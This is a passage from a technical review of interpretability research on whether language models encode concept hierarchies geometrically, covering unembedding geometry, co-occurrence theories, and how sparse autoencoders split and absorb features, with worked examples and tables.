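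Park, the lead author of the original paper, had already replied to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a shorter first version of the critique. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a revised paper with a stricter test. In that test, the researchers drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The shuffled vectors now gave a cosine of about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

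The test supports a narrower claim, that words in a real category share a component that barely depends on which words enter the sample. Extending their derivation for random vectors to separate 70% samples gives an expected cosine of −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words, and −0.14 when it has a fifth. The shuffled result is therefore about what sampling noise would produce. Real categories avoid it because of their shared component. Once that component exists, averaging explains much of the rest of the result. If a parent's vector is the average of all its words, its children's increments, weighted by their numbers of words, sum to zero, so their products with the parent, weighted the same way, must average zero.

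Individual children could still deviate. If bird words were further along the animal direction than fish words, for example, bird's increment would point partly along that direction and fish's partly against it. The near-zero cosines suggest that such imbalances are small in Gemma's whitened space, although LDA makes this outcome more likely because it selects directions along which a concept's words have similar values. The result also depends on whitening, since the cosines were no longer close to zero when Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors without whitening them.

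Simplices are even weaker evidence, because almost any handful of vectors forms one in 2,048 dimensions. A reader of the shorter critique worried that ChatGPT's "random" words might be related, so he drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. These also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal simplices. A component shared by each kind of animal would produce that difference.

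The critics also objected that joy and sadness appeared perpendicular in their plots, when opposites should point in opposite directions. Park replied that the critics' plot didn't use an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors, their cosine was 0.22. A positive cosine is compatible with the theory because joy and sadness are both emotions and should share a parent component. In the worked family, the siblings had a cosine of 0.6 even though their increments were exact opposites.

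Two of Park and colleagues' results are much harder to attribute to averaging. First, a category's direction extends to held-out words, which were not used to estimate it. The second result is better evidence of a hierarchy. Concepts close together in WordNet, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors in Gemma even when they have no words in common, and this similarity largely disappears after shuffling. Gemma's unembedding vectors therefore group categories into broader ones, a pattern that *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces to the statistics of text.

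### From unembedding vectors to internal activations

None of this shows that the internal layers where researchers train SAEs have the same geometry. An activation vector in those layers depends on all the text so far and combines information about that text with information about what may come next. When the model processes "violin", for example, the activation may carry information that helps predict "bow". The unembedding vector for "violin" only sets the score for producing that word.

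Whitening also lacks the same justification in the model's internal layers, because Park and colleagues derive their space from the formula that links h and the unembedding vectors to probabilities. They leave the geometry of internal layers as an open question. The usual SAE loss measures ordinary squared distance on activations, so directions at right angles in whitened space need not correspond to latents at right angles. Park and colleagues' method also covers only concepts expressed in single tokens, so it leaves out multi-word names and subjects such as gravitation in physics papers.

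In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the pattern in the internal layers of 19 language models and 25 vision models, recording the activations after every transformer block. They represented each concept by the average over its examples, took parents and children from WordNet, and reduced and whitened the activations. Averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, the cosine was 0.72 between a child and its parent, about 0 between a child's increment and its parent, and about −0.30 between the increments of two siblings. The pattern held at every layer.

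The averaging problem may apply here too. Suppose a parent's vector is the average of four equally long child vectors that have nothing to do with one another. The expected cosines are then close to two of the reported values:

| Pair of vectors | Four unrelated children | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Increment and parent | 0 | about 0 |
| Increments of two siblings | −0.33 | about −0.30 |

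The cosine is negative because the siblings' increments sum to zero, so they can't all point the same way. Shang and colleagues suggest that the negative cosine helps the model tell siblings apart, but the arithmetic would produce it even without that benefit. If they had estimated each parent from separate examples, noise in the parent's vector would tend to make the siblings' increments look more alike, so a cosine of −0.30 would be more informative.

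The cosine of 0.72 is harder to get from unrelated children. Together with the other two cosines, it implies a cosine of roughly 0.37 between siblings, whereas unrelated concepts would have a cosine of about zero. Shang and colleagues report that siblings are positively similar, though less so than a child and its parent. As with the unembedding vectors, the sign of a hierarchy is the similarity between separate concepts under the same parent.

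Shang and colleagues also compared language models by rotating one model's activations to match another's. The difference between two concepts, such as dog minus cat, then pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. A quirk of one model's training is unlikely to explain this agreement. But the differences between individual image captions also agreed, with a cosine similarity of 0.73, so the models share far more than a tree of categories.

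Another approach is to test whether a child's activation reveals its parent, without considering angles. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, including names that span several tokens. For each level of each hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from a child's activation (e.g. Osaka's) to its parent's (Japan's). They then used the maps in reverse to find a direction for each parent, and assigned each child to the parent whose direction best matched the child's activation.

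The researchers tested the maps on branches they had not used to fit them. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method chose the correct parent for 52% of research topics, 68% of places, 72% of organisms, 89% of people and 93% of organisations. A standard linear classifier scored between 36% and 72%. Using the average of a parent's children as the parent's direction did worst, with 29% to 47%. These tests included only relations that the model had identified correctly in a multiple-choice quiz.

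The results show that intermediate layers contain information about parents in a simple, linear form. It is less clear whether the model arranges this information as a tree. Earlier studies had found that linear maps also work for relations that don't involve categories, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. And because Sakata and colleagues used a separate map for each level, the answers for a single item can contradict each other. Their method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but also, correctly, in Eastern Asia. It classed a dolphin correctly as a cetacean, but also as a fish.

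Their comparison of the maps is more relevant to hierarchy. In models with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, information about parents occupied about 150 to 250. Each subject used largely its own dimensions, but the arrangement within them was similar across subjects. This suggests that the models encode the hierarchies of places and organisms in a comparable way. Their interventions also changed the models' predictions in many cases.

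Similar directions in a model can also come from relations other than category membership. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard, in intermediate layers of two Llama models. The three largest components accounted for over 45% of the variation in these directions in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the directions had been perpendicular. The angles between directions closely matched people's associations in a survey, and pushing a word towards "beautiful" could also make the model more likely to call it "soft". An SAE trained on these activations could therefore have neighbouring latents for beauty and softness, although neither is a kind of the other.

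## Could word co-occurrence alone produce this geometry?

The best evidence of a hierarchy in Gemma's unembedding vectors was that categories with no words in common, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors when they share a parent. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart argue that a model could acquire this similarity just by learning which words often appear near each other. They measured how co-occurrence changes with distance in WordNet, worked out how word vectors would be arranged as a result, and then looked for that arrangement in Gemma.

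### From word counts to word vectors

Their theory starts with word2vec, which is far simpler than a language model. It learns one vector for each word from a large body of text, and that vector is the same in every sentence. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) explains that training word2vec with its usual objective implicitly compresses a table of how often words co-occur.

Nava and Wyart use a version of this table in which the entry for words i and j is

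M*ᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of i and j, and PᵢPⱼ is the share expected by chance. The entry is 0 when two words co-occur as often as expected, 0.67 when they co-occur twice as often, and −2 when they never do, and it can't exceed 2.

Under a simplified form of the objective, word2vec chooses the vectors so that the dot product of any two words is as close as possible to their entry in the table. Words that often appear together therefore get similar vectors. Reproducing a table for thousands of words exactly can take thousands of dimensions, so a model with fewer has to drop some detail, and the table's eigenvectors determine which.

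An eigenvector of the table is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that keeps its shape when we replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the words' numbers, using that word's row of the table as the weights. Most patterns change shape. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the eigenvector grows or shrinks. With d dimensions, word2vec keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each one is its number in the unit-length eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

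### A four-word example

Suppose the table covers only "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Each word has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its sibling (the other plant or the other animal) and 0.25 to its two cousins. The table then has these eigenvectors:

| Pattern | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
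| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the new number for "flower" is 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1, the same as before, so the eigenvalue is 1. In the third row, that number is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while "bird" and "fish" stay at zero because the contributions from "flower" and "tree" cancel.

With all four dimensions, the words have these coordinates:

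flower = (0.71, 0.5, 0.5, 0)
tree = (0.71, 0.5, −0.5, 0)
bird = (0.71, −0.5, 0, 0.5)
fish = (0.71, −0.5, 0, −0.5)

A representation with one dimension gives all the words the same vector. With two, it separates plants from animals but still gives "flower" and "tree" the same vector. Separating the words within each pair requires the third and fourth dimensions. A representation with few dimensions therefore keeps the broad split and loses the fine ones, although nothing in the table marks one split as broader.

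The example also has the right angles that Park and colleagues predicted. The average of the two plants is (0.71, 0.5, 0, 0), and the increment from that average to "flower" is (0, 0, 0.5, 0), which is perpendicular to the average. Park and colleagues derived this arrangement from how a concept's vector should affect the model's predictions, whereas here it follows from a table of similarities.

### The two theorems

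Nava and Wyart counted co-occurrences in the English Wikipedia of November 2023 to find out what real similarities look like. They stripped the text down to nouns and counted pairs up to 16 nouns apart, giving closer pairs more weight. They kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and they could match to one WordNet sense each. The distance between two nouns is the number of links between them in the WordNet tree, so siblings are two links apart and cousins four.

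The average entry of M* falls roughly exponentially with distance d:

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

Each extra link multiplies the average by about 0.29, a much steeper fall than in the example. If a word's similarity with itself is 1, siblings have a similarity of about 0.085 and cousins about 0.007. With these values, the four eigenvalues would be 1.10, 1.07, 0.92 and 0.92. The order is the same as before, but the broad split is hardly stronger than the fine ones. The broad split becomes clearer if the table also includes the words "organism", "plant" and "animal", which are only one link from their children. The eigenvalues are then 1.76 for the shared pattern, 1.38 for plants against animals, and 0.92 for the splits within each pair. Much of the broad split therefore depends on having the category names in the text.

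The theorems assume that similarity depends only on distance and that all words at the same level of the tree have the same number of children. The first theorem shows that some eigenvectors depend only on a word's level in the tree, while each of the others contrasts the branches below a single branching point and is zero everywhere else.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the plant branch with the animal branch changes no distances, so the table stays the same. Suppose a pattern is positive on one branch, negative by the same amounts on the other, and zero elsewhere. Multiplying it by the table gives another pattern of this kind. A word outside the two branches is equally far from each word in one branch and its counterpart in the other, so their contributions cancel and the outside word stays at zero. Inside the branches, the new values are again equal and opposite. Multiplication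 therefore never mixes contrasts at different branching points, so the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each contains contrasts at only one branching point.

The second theorem orders the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives every word a positive number, like the shared pattern in the example. Among the rest, the strongest contrast at a high branching point has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the strongest contrast at a lower one. This is because the table that governs contrasts in a small subtree is one corner of the table for a larger subtree, and enlarging a symmetric table can't reduce its largest eigenvalue.

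This ordering follows from the regularity of the tree, whether or not similarity falls with distance. But if similarity does fall with distance, every word on one branch has the same sign in the strongest contrast. Otherwise, that contrast might group "plant" with "bird" and "fish".

### Testing the theory on Gemma

WordNet is far from regular, so Nava and Wyart searched it for regular 15-word trees, in which every word has two children for three generations below the root. They found such trees under 21 root words, including "organism" and "cognition", and sampled up to 5,000 trees per root.

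For each tree, they made one table of similarities from the fitted curve and another from the dot products of the actual word vectors. They then compared the top k eigenvectors of one table, as a group, with those of the other, because when patterns such as flower against tree and bird against fish have equal eigenvalues, the eigenvectors can be any mixture of them. The score is 1 if the two groups span the same space and averages k/15 if one of them is random.

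Word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both scored well above a control that shuffled the vectors among all the words. They also beat a stricter control that kept each tree's 15 vectors but shuffled their positions in the tree. The result didn't depend on the curve being exponential. Unlike the right angles that Park and colleagues reported, it also held for Gemma vectors that were centred but not whitened.

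Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of the Wikipedia table instead of training word2vec, so their result in effect tests only whether the scatter in real word counts obscures the average trend. Gemma is a better test because it learned from trillions of tokens of other text with a different objective.

Neither control tests a rival theory, however. Shuffling destroys every relation between the words, so beating the shuffled control shows that related words have similar vectors in roughly the pattern of the tree. Loose topic clusters might beat it too. Trees sampled from the same root can also share many words, so the thousands of trees aren't all independent tests.

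Nava and Wyart repeated Park and colleagues' test for right angles on artificial vectors, which they calculated from the fitted curve without a language model. The increments from parents to children were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, while those from randomly chosen parents were not. The angles were not exactly 90 degrees, even though the vectors had no noise, and they varied more than Gemma's.

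That result shows that tree-shaped similarities are enough to produce the right angles. But the pattern is easy to reproduce, since averaging already explains much of it. The artificial vectors also have the WordNet tree built in, because the curve is a function of WordNet distance. The evidence that ordinary text supplies such similarities is the decay that Nava and Wyart measured on Wikipedia.

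The decay also holds only on average, and individual pairs can depart from it widely. For example, "violin" and "bow" often appear together although neither is a kind of the other. The theory treats such departures as noise, but for an SAE they may be part of the signal, which would help explain why Templeton and colleagues found earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones.

### Related theories of analogies, circles and categories

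Two earlier papers used the same method to explain other shapes. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) studied why the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". They describe each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. The logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio is then a sum with one term for each attribute. Changing "man" to "woman" alters the same term as changing "king" to "queen", so both changes move the vector by the same amount.

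In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues study months and other continuous quantities. How often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so moving every month forward by one leaves the table of co-occurrence counts nearly unchanged. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves around the year. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and plotting the months along the first two gives a circle.

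The order in which distinctions appear, from coarse to fine, is weak evidence of a tree. A circle of months also gives a representation that separates distant seasons before neighbouring months, although the year has no branches. The shape of each contrast is better evidence. In a tree, each contrast should be flat within a branch and change abruptly between branches.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted every co-occurrence between two months from their Wikipedia table and recomputed the vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (excluding "May", which is ambiguous). This is because enough other words carry information about the season to recover the months' order. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". Korchinski and colleagues found similar robustness when they deleted the co-occurrences of the word pairs that make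 up an analogy.

If hierarchies are equally robust, removing every sentence that mentions both "bird" and "animal" would not remove the tree, because "nest", "feed" and "wild" would still connect the two words. Testing the theory by changing a language model's training text would then require changing a great deal of it. Nava and Wyart did not run such an experiment, so their evidence about Gemma is a match between a pattern in Wikipedia and a pattern in the model's weights.

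The idea that statistics alone can produce a hierarchy is older than these papers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, wanted to explain why children tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. They analysed a simple network that receives an item, such as a canary, salmon, oak or rose, and learns to predict its properties, such as whether it can fly. The table of items and properties breaks down into distinctions, each with a strength s (its singular value, which plays the role of an eigenvalue here). The time needed to learn a distinction is proportional to

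(1/s) × ln(s/ε)

where ε is a small number that reflects how weak the network's connections are at the start. Stronger distinctions take less time. Animals against plants is stronger than bird against fish because it accounts for more of the data, so the network learns it first.

This network learned from explicit lists of properties, whereas word2vec and language models learn only from text. Saxe and colleagues also found that narrower distinctions can be stronger than the broad split if items in the same category are so unlike one another that their similarities are negative. In the four-word example, a similarity of −0.2 between siblings and 0 between cousins would give flower against tree an eigenvalue of 1.2 and plants against animals 0.8. Nava and Wyart's measurements suggest that English nouns in the same category are not, on average, this dissimilar.

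A similar analysis may apply to language models, although they don't learn by compressing a table of neighbouring words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, instead use a table of which words ever follow which contexts. They argue that next-token prediction training arranges word vectors according to the strongest patterns in this table, and that the model learns those patterns first. In a small artificial dataset of sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Their theory also covers the vectors that represent contexts, which are closer to an SAE's inputs. But it assumes that each context's vector can take any value and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, far more dimensions than Gemma has.

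### What follows for the model

Park and colleagues arrived at this geometry by reasoning that a model needs to be able to switch between "bird" and "fish" without affecting "animal". Nava and Wyart's work makes the geometry weaker evidence for that reasoning. If ordinary co-occurrence leads to nearly the same geometry, finding it in a model doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

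They go further in their conclusion, writing that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results don't establish the second half of that claim. They show only that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern in word2vec-style vectors, which leaves open whether other pressures also shaped Gemma. The contrast with function is also less sharp than it sounds, because training rewards a language model for predicting the next word, and knowing which words appear together helps with that. The theory removes the need to assume an additional pressure towards categories as such.

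Nava and Wyart still call the geometry "real and robust", and their tests are evidence that Gemma has it. A model may also use structure that comes from word statistics. Karkada and colleagues trace circles and curves to the same kind of statistics, and they point out that language models use such shapes to add numbers.

The evidence is also much weaker for activations than for unembedding vectors. Nava and Wyart prompted Gemma and a small Llama model with single words such as "Animal". The middle-layer activations matched the theory better than shuffled vectors did, but much less closely than the unembedding vectors did. A single word is an unusual prompt, so the test provides little evidence about how the models represent words in ordinary sentences. The theory excludes ambiguous words because it can't account for how context determines their meaning.

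Unembedding vectors and activations also develop separately during training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tracked the unembedding vectors of the Pythia models using copies saved at many stages of training. Broad WordNet categories became detectable in these vectors between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By then, the models' final-layer activations already contained information, such as whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, that the unembedding vectors did not yet turn into correct predictions. A result about unembedding vectors therefore needs separate confirmation in activations, and vice versa.

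### Coarse-to-fine order and feature splitting

Adding dimensions to word2vec separates plants from animals and then flowers from trees, which resembles feature splitting in a widening SAE. The four-word example shows how close the two processes can be. Suppose an SAE has no bias, may use only one latent per word, and receives the four word vectors equally often. Their squared lengths add up to 4. The table compares the error that the best SAE leaves with the error of a representation that keeps the strongest eigenvectors:

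| Number of latents or dimensions | What the SAE's latents cover | SAE error | Eigenvector error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four words | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Plants; animals | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | One pair; each word of the other pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Each word separately | 0 | 0 |

If a model's activations had similarities like these, an SAE could plausibly produce a splitting tree that followed the taxonomy. But this match depends on the example being simple, and the theory doesn't predict what an SAE will do in general.

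When a representation gains an eigenvector that separates flowers from trees, it keeps the one that separates plants from animals, whereas the SAE's plant latent disappears when "flower" and "tree" latents replace it. An eigenvector can also represent both sides of a contrast, one as positive and the other as negative. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents for the same contrast.

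A bigger difficulty is that a space has only as many perpendicular eigenvectors as it has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues' narrowest SAE already had as many latents as the activations had dimensions, so they observed splitting only at widths where there were no more eigenvectors to add. An SAE's behavior at those widths depends on its being trained to use few latents at a time, and the theory includes no such constraint.

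Word frequency also matters, because an SAE's loss counts every token it receives, whereas M* corrects for how common each word is. Suppose "bird" and "fish" appear ten times as often as "flower" and "tree" in the SAE corpus. With two latents, separating plants from animals would now leave an error of 5.5 out of a total of 22. Using one latent mainly for "bird" and the other mainly for "fish", with the plants fitted in as well as possible, would leave only about 1.9. The SAE would therefore separate the two animals first, even though the word vectors and the hierarchy in them were unchanged.

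A theory of this kind also doesn't cover many of the splits in Anthropic's studies, because they separate uses of a single word, such as "the" in texts on different subjects, and word2vec has only one vector for each word.

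## Would an autoencoder split features whatever the model encodes?

An SAE's sparsity penalty can make splitting pay even when nothing about the model changes.

Suppose a model represents "dog" with a direction p, and the difference between a labrador and other dogs with a direction q. Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. The word "labrador" then produces the activation vector p + q, which an SAE can rebuild exactly in two ways:

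two latents: 1 · p + 1 · q, total activation 2
one latent: √2 · (p + q)/√2, total activation √2 ≈ 1.41

The second way lowers the loss by 0.59λ every time "labrador" appears, without reducing accuracy. In practice the penalty also pulls activations slightly below the values that would rebuild the vector exactly, but for ordinary values of λ the single latent still gives the lower loss. Training similarly favors the single latent in SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, because it leaves room for another latent to be active.

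Using a single latent reduces the sparsity penalty more when the hierarchy is deeper. If "labrador" is the sum of three perpendicular parts of length 1, for animal, dog and labrador, then the penalty is 3 with separate latents and √3, or about 1.73, with a single latent. This is a reduction of 42%, compared with 29% for two parts.

Now add poodles and beagles, each with its own perpendicular difference from the general dog direction. The table compares three sets of latents:

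| Latents | Number | Penalty on a breed name | Penalty on "dog" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, and each breed's difference | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Each whole breed | 3 | 1.41 | can't rebuild it exactly |
| Each whole breed, and dog | 4 | 1.41 | 1 |

If the SAE corpus contains only breed names, the second set is best because it has a lower penalty than the first and uses one fewer latent. The dog latent of a narrower SAE disappears, which is feature splitting. If "dog" also appears without a breed, the third set is best. Its dog latent fires on "dog" but not on "labrador", which is feature absorption. In both cases, the direction p is present in the activations for every dog, but no latent fires on all of them.

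### Splits without a hierarchy

The calculation applies to any two features that are sometimes present together, like French and legal text in the earlier example, so it doesn't depend on labradors being dogs. Dorrell credits Till (2024) with the more general argument that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time, one for its colour and one for its shape. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time.

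If the six directions are perpendicular, the "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the old "blue" latent and 0.5 with each other. Whole-breed latents have the same similarities to a latent along p and to each other. Someone following only the "blue" latent across widths would see it split into three narrower ones, just as "dog" does. The full graphs differ, because "blue square" is equally close to "square" and so has two parents. Bricken and colleagues' mathematics graph contains merges like this. Merges are more informative than splits, but they aren't decisive either, because real categories can overlap.

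An ordinary SAE encoder can compute a combination latent, which must be zero when only one of its parts is present. For perpendicular features a and b, an encoder vector of √2(a + b) with an offset of −√2 gives 0 when only one feature is present and √2 when both are. A latent with the encoder vector a − b activates on a alone but not when both are present.

Combinations also compete with rare features for latents. With λ = 0.1 and features of strength one, a latent for a pair whose members already have their own latents lowers the loss by about 0.056 whenever the pair occurs, while a latent for a feature the SAE had missed lowers it by about 0.90 whenever that feature occurs. The pair therefore gets the next latent if it is more than about 16 times as common as the missing feature. By this arithmetic, an SAE can start making combinations long before it has found every feature, so splitting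 isn't a sign that it has found them all.

The parent can be an artefact too. Shi and colleagues explain that an SAE with too few latents can lower its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one latent, which is called hedging. A wider SAE may then separate them. The diagram would show a parent with two children, although the model had only the two child features.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data don't even contain features that could combine. The data are two equally common round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with no smaller groups inside either cloud. For every penalty weight tested up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieves a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two latents. The extra latents presumably help reconstruct the scatter within each cloud, which is real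 variation but is not hierarchical.

The same researchers found a possible case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They looked for a two-valued attribute that records position in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct name. The SAE spread this attribute over at least ten latents, most of which fired on separate small sets of prompts with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have distinct roles in the model.

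### Absorption in a toy model and in Gemma

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when one feature implies another. They trained an SAE with four latents on vectors generated from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, each latent matched one feature.

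The researchers then changed one of the rarer features so that it occurred only alongside the common one, but kept its overall frequency at 5%. The common feature's latent then did not activate when the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The change did not affect the two independent features.

They also proved that the loss falls continuously on the way to this solution. In the notation of the dog example, let δ be the share of p that the labrador latent has taken over, from 0 to 1. The encoder vectors are p − δq for "dog" and q for "labrador", and the decoder directions are p and q + δp. On the input p + q, the activations are 1 − δ and 1. These rebuild the vector exactly for every δ:

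(1 − δ)p + 1 · (q + δp) = p + q

The total activation is 2 − δ, so it falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof doesn't fix the length of the decoder directions. If they must have length one, as in the standard recipe, the total is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.62 at the halfway point and 1.41 at the end. Since even a little absorption lowers the loss, training can move from separate latents to absorption without the loss rising along the way. The proof covers only this family of solutions, so it doesn't show that full absorption is the best overall.

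Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When the rarer feature appeared without the common one in 5% of its occurrences, the common feature's latent fired at about 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both.

For a test on a language model, Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, because it is a general property that the model demonstrably represents and that is easy to label. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by another word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, and compared the probes with latents from the public Gemma Scope SAEs. No latent identified first letters as well as the probes did.

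In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, a latent appeared to detect words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", a word that Gemma can spell and the probe classifies correctly. A different latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants fired instead.

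The cosine similarity between the "short" latent and the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off lowered the score for the letter S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, switching it off had little effect. Gemma was therefore using the general information that "short" begins with S, and the SAE had moved that information into a latent that appears to represent a single word.

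A splitting tree would probably miss this relation, because the two latents never fire together on "short" and their directions have little in common. A missing link between latents is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that relation.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Qwen and Llama models. They measured how often it occurred as a share of the words that the probe classifies correctly. The average reached about 35% in some SAEs and rose with width and sparsity. They consider the measure conservative because it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent dominates. Shi and colleagues point out that the rates depend on three thresholds set by hand and come without an estimate of false positives. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of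 Gemma, by which point the model has copied the letter information to a later token.

First letters form an unusual hierarchy because they have little to do with a word's meaning, so the 35% figure may not carry over to categories such as animals and dogs. The same experiment also found a more familiar split, which is easy to interpret, unlike the gap at "short". Words beginning with L had one latent for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter, and a probe using both was clearly better than one using either alone.

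### New information or old information again

If wider SAEs only recombined the information in narrower ones, their extra latents would add nothing new. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one reduced the reconstruction error, this suggested that the latent carried information the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rose, this suggested that the narrower SAE already reconstructed that part of the activation vector and the new latent duplicated it.

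Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrower SAE. They called those above 0.7 reconstruction latents and the rest novel latents. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give the counts for adding each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one:

| Type of latent | Error falls | Error rises |
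|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The narrower SAE has no similar latent, and its reconstruction is noticeably worse on text where that latent is active. Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the narrower SAE's error by almost 10%. Widening an SAE therefore captures new information as well as re-encoding old information, at least at these small widths.

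Reconstruction latents need different treatment because they overlap with existing ones. Leask and colleagues replaced the related latents in the narrower SAE with the wider SAE's versions. The average number of active latents fell, as expected from the penalty argument. Like the "blue square" latent, some of the replacements were close to several of the old latents.

However, the cosine threshold doesn't separate real distinctions from recombinations. In the earlier instrument example, each of the three narrower latents had a similarity of 0.82 to the broad one, so they would count as reconstruction latents even though they add information about the kind of instrument. A combination of three perpendicular features has a similarity of only 0.58 to each of them, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three. This second kind of misclassification seems uncommon in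 this pair of SAEs, since nearly all the novel latents reduced the reconstruction error. The 281 reconstruction latents that also reduced it are harder to interpret. Some may carry finer distinctions, and others may only compensate for activations that the penalty had made too small.

Bussmann and Leask also built an SAE by collecting novel latents from SAEs of every width and retraining the decoder. With 40,214 latents, it reconstructed activations more accurately than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison isn't fair, because the combined SAE also had far more latents active at once, but the result fits the view that a wide SAE uses many of its latents to increase sparsity.

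In a second experiment, Leask and colleagues looked for parts inside individual latents. They trained a much smaller SAE, which they called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of one SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

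These parts were meaningful enough that GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of them, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. The researchers concluded that wide SAEs often build latents by combining simpler ones, and that no width therefore produces a list of indivisible features. This counts against Bricken and colleagues' "true features" conjecture.

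The Einstein latent also fits poorly in a tree of categories. Its parent could be "scientist" or "German", neither of which contains the other, and beginning with E is a fact about spelling.

The result is weaker evidence about the model itself. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and as an SAE it has the same bias towards sparse descriptions. Shi and colleagues also note that it analyses directions without testing activations or interventions. The model could have a dedicated feature for Einstein that shares parts with its features for other scientists because they have similar effects on the output, and the meta-SAE would break down its direction in the same way. Finding "scientist" inside "Einstein" shows that the directions overlap, but both a combination of simple features and a real hierarchy would produce that overlap.

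### Which latents can an optimal dictionary contain?

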